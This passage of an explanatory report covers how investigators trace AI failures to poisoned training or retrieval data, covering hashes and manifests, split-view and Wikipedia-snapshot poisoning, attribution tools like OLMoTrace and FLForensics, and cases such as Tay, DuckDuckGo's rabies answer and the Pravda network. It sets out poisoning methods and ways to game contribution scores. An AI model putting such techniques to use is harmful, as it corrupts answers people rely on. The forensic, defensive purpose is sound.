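The store may also change before anyone investigates. RAGOrigin still worked when the team added ten relevant texts per question after the failure, but the planted texts were still in the store during that test. An attacker who can edit the store might delete the planted page after it has caused the wrong answer, and a search of the current store would then not find it.

Search products that read the live web are especially exposed to planted documents, and content from manipulated pages has already appeared in their answers. A page's owner can change it at any time without access to the operator's systems. If the operator saved only the link, an investigator may find a harmless page and conclude that the model made up the answer. A saved copy of the page lets the investigator replay the failure. It may also show that the page changed afterwards, though an honest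 owner who noticed the mistake would have changed it too.

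## What can records of where data came from prove?

The tracing methods can identify a suspect document, but an investigator needs records made before the failure to find out who supplied it. Good records can show exactly which file a model learned from, when the lab collected it and which account it came from, but not whether the person behind the account was honest.

### Hashes, manifests and signatures

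A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and finding two files with the same hash is meant to be infeasible. If a lab recorded a document's hash when it collected the document, an investigator can recalculate the hash to check whether the file has changed since.

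If the lab kept only a page's hash and the page has since disappeared, the investigator can't recover the text from the hash, but can use it to check whether a web archive's copy is identical to the page the lab collected. Someone who can alter the file may also be able to alter the recorded hash.

Signatures make it harder to alter data and its recorded hashes undetected. A supplier lists every file in a delivery with its hash in a manifest, then signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. One signature protects all 40,000 documents in a batch, because a changed document would no longer match its hash in the manifest.

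A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since. Suppose the bank receives a batch of help pages signed with a contractor's key, and one page contains a fraudster's phone number. If the signature is valid, the number was there when the batch was signed, so nobody who handled the batch afterwards inserted it. But, like the contractor's account log in the earlier example, the signature doesn't show who used the key or whether they knew the number was false. It also doesn't prove when the batch was signed, because a signer can set a computer's clock back. Proving the date requires a timestamp from an independent party.

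The NSA guidance makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits. They help establish where a picture came from, but they don't show that it is true.

### Following one document back to an account

Suppose the bank's assistant gives the wrong number even without retrieving any pages, and a search of its training data leads to a wiki article about lost cards. A data supplier had crawled the wiki, cleaned the text and sold it to the bank. The investigator has to connect six records:

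| Link | Record | What it shows | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to document | Manifest of the training run | The training data included a file with this hash | The document may belong to another version of the dataset |
| Document to saved page | Log of cleaning steps | The supplier removed menus and left the number alone | The number may have entered during cleaning |
| Saved page to date | Crawl log | The crawler fetched the page at 02:10 on 14 March | The investigator doesn't know which version of the article to check |
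| Page to edit | The wiki's revision history | An edit at 23:30 on 13 March added the number, and another editor removed it at 08:00 | The current article looks harmless, and nobody can say when the number was there |
| Edit to account | The wiki's user records | The account "cardhelp7" made the edit | The trail ends at the wiki |
| Account to person | Login records | Somebody logged in from a hotel's network | The trail ends at the account |

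The second link needs its own record because cleaning a page changes its hash. The NSA and its partners recommend storing each permanently altered item as a new entry and documenting the changes.

An investigator can sometimes work out when a page was crawled even if the crawl log is lost. If the saved page survives, its text will match only the version that was online between 23:30 and 08:00, so the crawl must have happened in those hours. If the supplier saved neither the page nor the time, the investigator can't date the crawl this way.

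Even the complete chain of records traces the edit only to a hotel network. The other edits by "cardhelp7" may be more informative. If the account put the same number into articles about six different banks, it is hard to believe that this was an honest mistake.

For fine-tuning data, an upload log or an annotation log takes the place of the wiki's history. An annotation log should include the instructions annotators had at the time. In the earlier example of 300 wolf photographs labelled as dogs, the log might show that everyone who used the third version of the instructions labelled wolves this way. The instructions would then be the likely cause. If only one annotator did it, the investigator should talk to that person.

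A bill of materials for a model lists the datasets, earlier models and software that went into it, with their versions. It helps an investigator trace a bad dataset to every model that used it, including models that other companies later fine-tuned.

### Why a link is weaker evidence than a hash

Many large image datasets are lists of links and captions, because storage costs, privacy or copyright prevent the maintainers from distributing the pictures. The NSA guidance takes its estimates of the cost of poisoning such datasets from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes an attack called split-view poisoning, in which the maintainer who listed a link and the lab that later downloads it receive different content.

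The attacker controls the picture but not the caption, which is already in the list. Controlling the picture was enough to poison a model in a simulation with LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures on their own computers and trained a model on the result. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time.

Pages also change for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of CC3M, a 2018 set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, and downloaded the pictures again from the same links in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the original hash. An investigator with only the links would therefore get a different file for 62% of the pictures still online.

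A changed hash is weak evidence of an attack, because pictures also change for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains whose pictures and owner had both changed. In CC3M they found one, which a company that resells domain names was using to show advertisements. Exact hashes flagged two more, but their owners had only let the registration lapse and saved the pictures in a different format. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022. The researchers checked a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved and found nothing malicious, although a sample of that size could easily miss a small attack.

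The time each file was downloaded also matters. The researchers bought expired domains listed in ten datasets and logged the requests for pictures. Some users downloaded a whole dataset in a few hours, and others took several weeks. Two labs that trained on the same dataset may therefore have received different pictures. A record that gives one date for the whole download may also be wrong by weeks for a particular file.

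After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their pictures. An investigator should check what a published hash covers. One LAION release had hashes of the web addresses and captions, which would stay the same if somebody replaced the picture. Hashes that tolerate resizing would cause fewer false alarms, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture whose hash matches the original's.

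### Edits made just before a snapshot

Everyone who downloads the same Wikipedia snapshot gets the same text, but that text can include a false edit that someone made just before the snapshot. Programs copy English Wikipedia's articles in order of ID number, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month and taking most of a day, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. Roughly 32% of the edits that other editors later reversed had lasted more than an hour, so a well-timed edit has a good chance of getting into the snapshot.

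The snapshot doesn't record when the program copied each article, but an investigator can estimate this from the same regularity and the edit times that Wikipedia publishes. The program must have copied the article after the last edit in the snapshot and before the first edit missing from it. Because the program works through the articles in order, the edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval. Carlini and colleagues' estimates were wrong by at most 27 minutes on average.

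This timing can be evidence of intent. Snapshots are about 365 hours apart on average, so an edit made at a random time has about a 1 in 365 chance of falling in the last hour before the program copies its article. Wikipedia has so many editors that many innocent edits will fall in that hour. But if one account made three false edits before three different snapshots, the chance of all three falling in the last hour at random is about 1 in 49 million. The investigator would still need to rule out a routine, such as an editor who always works on those dates.

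### Finding an answer in the training text

An investigator who has the full training data can also search it for the words of a wrong answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of them, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
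2. Keep the most unusual ones. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a passage's tokens and prefers the lowest results. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 passages.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each passage, picking ten at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the question and the whole answer.

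The search is fast because the researchers sorted every position in the training text in advance by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words. A trace took about 4.5 seconds on average. For most pretraining documents, the user can also see the original page's address, which gives an investigator a place to start looking for the document's source.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from a document that worded it differently, or repeated a phrase it had seen thousands of times. If 1,000 documents contain a phrase and only one is planted, the tool has a 1% chance of fetching the planted one for that phrase. The ranking measures whether a document is on the same subject, not whether it influenced the model.

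The matching words may also be in a harmless part of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements. About 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision.

Small changes in wording can hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with a rival method on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better on extracts of seven tokens but much worse on extracts longer than 15. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short pieces that remain appear in many unrelated files.

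The tool would probably work well on the bank's phone number, which is rare and has to be exact. A page with that number would be an obvious candidate for a removal test. If the number appears nowhere in the training data, even with different spacing, the model probably made it up or took it from a retrieved page. The tool would help little with Souly and colleagues' backdoor, because the random gibberish it produces has no source to match.

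### Tracing a failure to a contributor

In federated learning, the organisation that trains a model never sees the data. Participants such as hospitals train copies of the model on their own records and send a central server only the changes to the model's parameters. The organisation can't search the records for a suspect document, but it may be able to find the participant whose changes caused a failure.

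Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, propose a method called FLForensics. During training, the server saves the shared model and every participant's changes at regular intervals, by default every tenth round. After a failure, it gives each participant a score:

s = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓₜ · gₜ

Here gₜ is the participant's change in round t, αₜ is the step size, and ∇ℓₜ is the direction that would make the model less confident in the wrong answer. A high score means the participant pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

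An honest participant can also score highly. If an image model wrongly answers "cat", a participant with thousands of real cat pictures will have pushed it towards "cat" in general. The server therefore calculates a second score, s′, for an unrelated input with the same label. The participant with the cat pictures should score highly on both inputs, while an attacker should score highly only on the failing input.

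The server then groups participants with similar scores and keeps the groups whose average s is positive. It flags a group if its ratio s′/s is no higher than the ratio for all the groups it kept, taken together. For example, suppose it keeps two groups of equal size. The first has average scores of s = 8 and s′ = 1, and the second has s = 6 and s′ = 9. Their ratios are 0.125 and 1.5, and the combined ratio is 10/14, or about 0.71, so the server flags only the first group.

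In tests with 20% malicious participants, FLForensics classified at least 95% of participants correctly for every combination of three attacks and five datasets. But if any group has a positive score, the method will label at least one participant malicious, even when there was no attack. This happens because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group's ratio is always at or below it.

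Jia and colleagues suggest checking first whether the failure came from an attack. If s and s′ are similar in every remaining group, the server treats the failure as an ordinary error. This check correctly classified 48 of 50 attacks and 49 of 50 ordinary errors. As with Poison Forensics, an honest participant who systematically mislabelled one kind of picture would probably look like an attacker. The method also doesn't work on indiscriminate poisoning.

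*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) covers data owners who train a model together while cryptography keeps each owner's data secret. The method scores every training example with Hammoudeh and Lowd's gradient measure, then averages each owner's highest scores (the top 32 in the main image tests), because averaging an owner's whole dataset would hide a few poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones. The researchers measured the scores that ordinary errors produce in clean models and set the limit for suspicion so that only 0.1% of those scores would exceed it.

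In tests with ten data owners, UTrace identified at least 95% of the malicious ones when the attack used a simple patch as a trigger. It did much worse on clean-label poison. In the Witches' Brew attack, it identified a lone malicious owner half the time, and when four owners shared the poison it identified none of them. An owner that UTrace doesn't identify may therefore still be malicious. Its ranking of owners was more useful than the limit, since a malicious owner ranked first in every Witches' Brew test. But some owner also ranks first after an ordinary error, so ranking first doesn't prove that an owner poisoned the data.

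As with the retrieval methods, a false report could incriminate an innocent owner. Rose and colleagues suggest cryptographic commitments as a protection.

Some shared projects also score participants to decide how much to pay them. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a participant can manipulate these scores. In one test with ten participants, the lowest-ranked one rose to second place while the model's accuracy rose from 76.75% to 77.59%. In eight other tests, the lowest-ranked participant rose to between fourth and seventh place, though accuracy fell by up to 4.4 percentage points. A standard filter for abnormal changes almost never caught the manipulation.

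That study shows that a high contribution score is poor evidence of honesty. The manipulation also lowered the scores of most honest participants, who might then look like the weak contributors. Because the scores measure how much each participant improves the model, the results don't show that the same manipulation would work against FLForensics or UTrace.

### What official guidance and EU law require

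The NSA guidance, published in May 2025, is advice and not a legal requirement. It recommends that organisations:

- keep a signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed
- sign the original data, and have whoever makes a later change sign that change
- check hashes when downloading data, and discard files that don't match
- check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop for a full audit if the check fails
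- consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised.

These steps would give an investigator most of the records in the wiki example. But a supplier can honestly certify poisoned data if nobody has discovered the poison yet. The advice to discard files would also have removed 62% of the CC3M pictures that were still online, nearly all of them probably harmless. The guidance adds that organisations should not store suspicious data, which makes sense for a training set but destroys evidence. A lab should keep a copy of anything it rejects, stored separately from the training data, and record its source and when it arrived.

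The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site, this applies to models released from 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) covers the provider, the model, the types of data and the overall size of the training data, and includes links to earlier versions of the summary.

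An auditor can compare two versions of a provider's public data summary to see whether the provider reported a change in its data around the time a failure began. The summary doesn't list individual documents, so it won't identify who supplied a few hundred poisoned ones. To find the supplier, the auditor has to ask the provider for its hashes, crawl logs and upload records.

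## What decided the published cases?

Companies rarely publish the hashes, crawl logs and upload records that would settle whether a suspected poisoning was real. Public knowledge of real cases comes mostly from company statements, attackers who advertise what they are doing, and outsiders who check what they can access. Each of the eight cases below has an account from someone who took part or investigated. Four are usually attributed to deliberate manipulation of data, researchers disagree about a fifth, and the other three had different causes.

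### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Gmail users can report a message in the spam folder as "not spam", and such reports can influence how the filter treats later mail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups abuse this by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate, hoping to shift the boundary the filter has learned. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

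A surge of "not spam" reports can also have an innocent cause. If a careless update makes the filter too strict, thousands of people may mark their newsletters as "not spam" in the same week. Google could tell the difference from the messages and the accounts that reported them. Bursztein doesn't publish that evidence, so readers have to rely on the company's judgement. That judgement is fairly credible, because Google could see the evidence and because large numbers of "not spam" reports on obvious spam are hard to explain as an honest mistake.

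Bursztein describes four attempts to poison a deployed spam filter, but doesn't report that any of them let more spam through. The case is good evidence that attackers try to poison deployed systems, but it includes no failure to trace.

Some of the defences in the same article would also help to establish cause. One is to run a newly trained filter on the same mail as the old one, without letting the new one act, and compare the results. If the new filter accepts exactly the kind of message that the suspicious accounts had reported as not spam, Google could run a removal test by training a third filter without those accounts' reports.

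Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from abuse is responsible for it. Google has seen "countless cases" in which attackers inflated the popularity of legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get an innocent user penalised.

### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a case from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks people's files and demands payment. They found that someone had uploaded many samples of that family within a short time to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products. Security companies also use the uploaded files to improve their own detectors.

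A real outbreak could look much the same at first, since criminals often release many variants of one program to get past antivirus software. But these files had equivalent text strings, code that was 74% to 98% similar, and the same compile time, which is recorded when a programmer builds a program from its source code. A criminal who built a hundred variants separately would normally produce a hundred different compile times, so the identical times suggest that somebody built one program and then altered copies of it. The researchers concluded that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions so that each copy looks different.

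Some of the mutated ransomware samples didn't run, and *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early version of the entry credited to Christiaan Beek of McAfee, reports that most didn't. Several antivirus companies still began to classify them as the ransomware. A program that can't run can't lock anyone's files, so a large number of broken samples is poor evidence of an outbreak.

McAfee therefore had strong evidence that somebody manufactured the samples, but weaker evidence of why. The uploader may have wanted to corrupt the companies' training data. But someone who was only trying out metame, or checking which mutants the scanners would miss, could have uploaded the same files. The uploader's other submissions might have helped distinguish these motives, but neither account describes those submissions.

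The effect on the detectors is also uncertain. The early version of the entry states that the mutants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify this family, but it gives no example of a model that got worse. Labeling a broken copy of ransomware as ransomware isn't obviously a mistake. To show harm, a company would have had to train its detector with and without the mutants, and find harmless programs that only the detector trained with them flagged, or real ransomware that only that detector missed.

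### What did Tay learn?

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman and was meant to adapt to the people who talked to it. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist.

Microsoft blamed Tay's Twitter rants on an attack. A spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, then apologised for the company in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). As PCWorld reported, Lee accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee "this specific attack" but didn't explain how it worked.

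MITRE ATLAS lists the incident as "Tay Poisoning" and names users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, as the attackers. But two mechanisms could have produced the offensive tweets, and only one is poisoning. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that users had exploited the request "repeat after me". If Tay only repeated the next sentence, the users were crafting inputs at run time and the model learned nothing. The users had poisoned the data it learned from if Tay also added the phrase to its vocabulary and later used it with someone else.

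A screenshot of an offensive tweet can show which of these happened only if it includes the message before it. If that message was "repeat after me", parroting is enough to explain the reply. An offensive reply to a stranger's ordinary question is better evidence of learning, although Tay might have been able to give that reply at launch. Microsoft could have tested this by putting the same ordinary questions to a copy of Tay saved before launch and another saved 16 hours later. Its public explanation didn't include such a comparison.

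Tay may not have written all of its tweets either. According to Wikipedia, Abby Ohlheiser of *The Washington Post* suspected that Microsoft's staff had begun to edit or influence Tay's replies during the day, because several answers about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, were almost identical. If so, some of the public tweets reflect what employees wrote rather than what Tay had learned.

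Microsoft's account makes it likely that a group of users deliberately tried to make Tay offensive. It is much less certain that they did so by changing what Tay had learned, even though Tay is one of the best-known examples of data poisoning.

### A rabies joke in a search summary

In June 2026, Search Assist, the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, falsely told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited an article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated report from ABC News. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

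The obvious alternative explanation was that the model had made up the story of Trump's death. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the answer partly to the AI's poor handling of its sources and partly to a coordinated campaign. Both have some support. The system should not have cited the ABC report, which was about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies and didn't mention Trump.

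The citations made this case unusually easy to investigate. DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that every Search Assist answer links to one or two sources, so an outsider had only two documents to read. The WKNA49 article contained the whole false story.

The WKNA49 article's wording connects it to r/poisonai, a Reddit group. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) quotes a post from the group in which Trump let Vice President JD Vance bite him because Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had promised that the bite would bring immortality and superpowers. In the post, Kennedy's evidence was an article he had written in red crayon at 14 on a restaurant's colouring sheet. The WKNA49 article, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, also includes the bite and the superpowers, and attributes the advice to "literature Kennedy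 produced during his youth".

Two writers are very unlikely to have invented all this independently. The differences also suggest that the article copied the post, because "Literature Kennedy produced during his youth" looks like a solemn paraphrase of the crayon joke rather than its source. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI and that based its story on the group's work. The times of the post and the article would confirm which came first.

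Retrieval is a much better explanation for DuckDuckGo's false answer than poisoned training data, which Gray suggests by writing that the company's language model absorbed the false information. The invented death was dated 7 June, and the press was reporting the false answer by 25 June. Dellinger notes that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. One of those companies would have had to collect the story, train on it and release the new model within 18 days. DuckDuckGo also fixed the answer itself, which it couldn't have done by retraining another company's model.

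The evidence of intent is stronger than in most cases because the group more or less states its purpose in its name. It has existed since January 2026 and had about 45,000 members when the false answer appeared. The group stays in character, describing itself as a source of "Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information", and its members complain when chatbots say that Vance is alive. An investigator who read only one post might take its author for a crank or a victim of the hoax, so the name and the pattern across many posts are better evidence.

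This evidence applies to the Reddit users, but not necessarily to whoever runs WKNA49. If a program automatically rewrote popular posts as news, the site's owner may have wanted only advertising revenue. The site would then have published the page that misled Search Assist without any intent to corrupt an AI system, although the Reddit users who wrote the original posts did have that intent. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel, which shows how easily even a journalist can misjudge a source.

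The users' questions probably mattered too. A widely shared screenshot shows the answer to "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he died. Honest news sites had written nothing about an event that never happened, so the pranksters had filled a data void and their hoax was the best match available. Gray reports that people also got the false answer when they asked whether the president was dead, which someone might ask in good faith. DuckDuckGo could use its logs to count how many people asked that.

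The attack method alone can't establish intent. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that such poisoning works much like the marketing that brands now aim at AI search engines. A company that fills Reddit with praise for its own product also changes what chatbots tell people, but it would consider this successful marketing.

### Did the Pravda network change chatbots' answers?

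The rabies story had a visible source and a group that wanted credit for it. The Pravda network of Kremlin-linked websites is harder to judge. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that NewsGuard counted about 150 sites in the network, which had spread at least 207 false claims, and tested ten major chatbots. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "distorting how large language models process and present news" by flooding search results and web crawlers.

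Alyukov and colleagues later found far fewer repetitions and pointed to data voids as the better explanation. The two audits asked different questions in different ways:

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Starting point | 15 false claims spread by the network | 13 prompts, from widely covered subjects to obscure ones |
| Style of question | Neutral, leading, and posing as someone who wants to spread the claim | Varied how narrow the question was |
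| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

NewsGuard's prompts were suited to testing whether chatbots can be made to repeat the network's claims. NewsGuard started with claims it knew were on the sites, and two of its three styles of question pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. If chatbots repeated a claim after 5% of neutral questions and 47% of each of the other two kinds, the overall rate would still be 33%. An ordinary user therefore can't tell from the headline figure how often to expect a false answer.

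To learn when the network's sites appear in answers, Alyukov and colleagues compared subjects that mainstream outlets had covered with subjects those outlets had not. This design is better for separating the effect of data voids from a general effect of flooding the web, but each prompt accounts for 32 answers, so replacing one subject could have noticeably changed the result. NewsGuard's set of 15 claims has the same weakness.

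The audits differ less on how often chatbots link to the Pravda network than on how often they repeat its false claims as fact. NewsGuard found direct links to the network's stories in 56 of 450 answers, or 12%, while the later study found them in 8%. Both results suggest that chatbots with web search sometimes retrieve Pravda pages. How often they then repeat the false claims depends heavily on how the question is asked and which version of the chatbot is used.

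NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), a routine audit of false claims in the news, found that 11 chatbots repeated the claims 30.9% of the time. The audit's percentages correspond to 330 answers, and with samples of this size, a gap of two or three percentage points could easily be chance. So chatbots repeated Pravda's claims about as often as the other claims NewsGuard tested that month. Some of those other claims may also have come from Russian sources, which makes the comparison less clean, but the 33% rate for Pravda's claims doesn't show that this network had any special effect.

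The rate also seems to have fallen quickly. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time, including when they didn't respond. Better filtering, different claims or newer versions of the chatbots may explain the drop. A month later, NewsGuard (2025) observed that reliable information on breaking news was "often scarce or delayed" compared with false claims, which is close to Alyukov and colleagues' explanation.

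Neither audit can establish that the network caused the false answers. A claim on a Pravda site may also have appeared on Russian state television, on social media or in articles debunking it, and a chatbot could have picked it up from any of these. A link to a Pravda page is evidence that the claim came from there, but as with any retrieved document, the answer may have had another cause. An operator could resolve much of this uncertainty with a removal test, which repeats the questions the chatbot got wrong, first with every Pravda site blocked from the search results and then with search switched off.

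The evidence of intent is indirect. According to the German broadcaster DW, some Pravda sites get only about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with more than 14 million for the website of the Russian state channel RT. Analysts suspect that so much material published for so few readers must be meant for machines. That is plausible, but the sites may just be bad at attracting people, or their operators may be paid by the article. The timing also counts slightly against the theory. The network started in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots were probably not its original target, though its operators could have adopted that aim later.

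The public evidence indicates that chatbots sometimes retrieve these pages and occasionally repeat their claims, mostly when few other sources are available. Nobody has shown that the network changed any model through its training data. Internal messages from the people who run the sites would reveal more about their purpose than another audit of chatbots.

### Three failures with other causes

Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated accidents. By 2025 it had appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, and several leading language models would produce it, which looks like the result of planting. The phrase first arose when someone digitised two papers from the 1950s and the software read across the page, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later,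 it turned up in Iranian papers, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

The team then had language models continue extracts from the old papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers concluded from what was known about each model's training data that the phrase had most likely entered through Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They couldn't confirm this route because the companies don't publish their full training data, but the phrase's innocent origin is well established.

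In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial models were unaffected and disputed press reports of losses above $10 million. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

When training runs keep going wrong, a team will normally suspect a software bug before it suspects a colleague. ByteDance evidently found something that convinced it an intern was responsible, and it alleged a motive. But its statement didn't include the evidence or specify what the intern had altered, so outsiders don't know what happened to the model. If the intern changed the training code and left the data alone, this was sabotage but not data poisoning.

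On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The behaviour started suddenly, affected users with nothing in common and stopped within hours. This pattern fits a change of instructions much better than a change in what the model had learned, though the appearance of the same unwanted topic regardless of the question could, on its own, suggest corrupted training data.

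xAI confirmed this the next day. It said that someone had modified Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began to publish its prompts, so that outsiders could check later versions. A log of prompt changes can settle the cause of such a failure in minutes. xAI didn't name the person responsible, and "unauthorised" describes a breach of procedure, not a motive. The employee may have wanted to damage Grok or may have believed that they were correcting it.

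### Did evidence from inside the models matter?

Evidence about people, accounts and files decided most of these cases. Google looked at reports of spam, McAfee compared uploaded programs, and journalists matched an article to a Reddit post. ByteDance and xAI relied on internal records. Systematic questioning of models played a large part in only two cases. It helped Snoswell and colleagues estimate when a phrase had entered the training data, but it has not resolved the Pravda dispute. None of the eight public accounts describes a test of removing training data.

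These cases don't show that analysing models is useless. The outsiders had no access to the weights or the training data, and several of the tracing methods described earlier didn't exist when Tay failed or when spammers attacked Gmail. Companies may also have run tests they never published. Evidence from inside a model also can't show motive, so it will seem unimportant in any list of cases chosen because somebody suspected an attack. The evidence about cause is the weakest part of the VirusTotal and Tay cases, and experiments on the models could have strengthened it.

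Company statements need particular care because the company that runs a system has the best evidence but also an interest in how people interpret the failure. Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and xAI all attributed an embarrassing answer to somebody's deliberate act, and ByteDance had reason to play down the damage. Such statements deserve more trust when outsiders can check part of them. Outsiders could read the page that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist cited, but they couldn't examine what Microsoft's Tay had learned.

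The cases that reach the public are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 groups poison AI systems, of which 20 are pranksters who want attention and 80 are fraudsters who don't. If the public identifies 90% of the pranksters and 5% of the fraudsters, it will know of 18 pranks and 4 frauds. Pranksters will make up 82% of the solved cases but only 20% of the attackers. An investigator who learned from those cases to expect a boast or an open campaign would miss most of the fraud.

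Catalogues of incidents have a similar problem. MITRE ATLAS classes 12 of its case studies numbered 7 to 21 as exercises, most of them by security researchers, and the other three as real incidents. Of those three, only Tay involved manipulated training data. The others were a malicious software package and a man who fooled an identity check with wigs. Ordinary errors are missing because few people would investigate an outdated phone number as thoroughly as a claim that a president died of rabies. The public record therefore can't show how common poisoning is, and the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that a failure was innocent.

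| Case | What settled it, if anything | Cause | Source | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Mass reports that Google judged malicious | No failure reported | Spammer groups, according to Google | Firm, if Google is right |
| VirusTotal | Identical compile times and use of metame | Effect on detectors not measured | Unknown uploader | Deliberate alteration, motive unknown |
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft's statement | Learning or mere repetition | Groups of users | Likely |
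| Rabies answer, 2026 | The cited page and its match with a Reddit post | Strong evidence for the cited page | r/poisonai, through WKNA49 | Strong for the group, unknown for the site |
| Pravda network | Nothing yet | Disputed | Kremlin-linked sites | Suspected |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Old scans, a Farsi spelling and tests of several models | Probably Common Crawl | Scanning and translation errors | No sign of any |
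| ByteDance, 2024 | The company's own inquiry | Interference with training, method not disclosed | One intern, according to ByteDance | Alleged by the company |
| Grok, 2025 | xAI's account of a prompt change | Strong evidence for the prompt | Someone with access, not named | Deliberate change, motive unknown |

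## How should a lab or auditor weigh the evidence?

Most investigators will have several pieces of evidence, each of which an innocent fault could also explain. Few will find something that settles the cause quickly, such as a log entry or a boast on Reddit. The order in which they act matters because an early repair can destroy evidence and an early accusation can harm an innocent supplier.

### An order of work

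The steps below start with quick checks and move to slower ones, with questions about people coming only after the investigator knows which data mattered. An outside auditor who can only query the model can still carry out some of these steps.

| Step | Why it comes at this point | What an auditor with only queries can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the model, data and logs | Repairs and routine deletion destroy evidence | Save every question and answer, and ask the lab to keep the rest |
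| 2. Reproduce the failure | Nobody can test a cause if the failure doesn't recur | All of it, if the same version is still running |
| 3. Exclude software and prompt changes | They are common, and good logs reveal them quickly | Compare dates with public release notes |
| 4. Define the affected inputs | This narrows the search and supplies fresh questions for testing | All of it |
| 5. Run a removal test | It shows whether the suspect data mattered | Little, unless users can switch search off or block a source |
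| 6. Trace the data's origin | This is slow and often needs outside suppliers' help | Examine cited public pages |
| 7. Consider intent | The investigator now knows whose conduct to examine | Use public evidence only |

An auditor without access to the model's weights or training data can show that a failure is real, repeatable and limited to certain inputs, but can rarely show what caused it.

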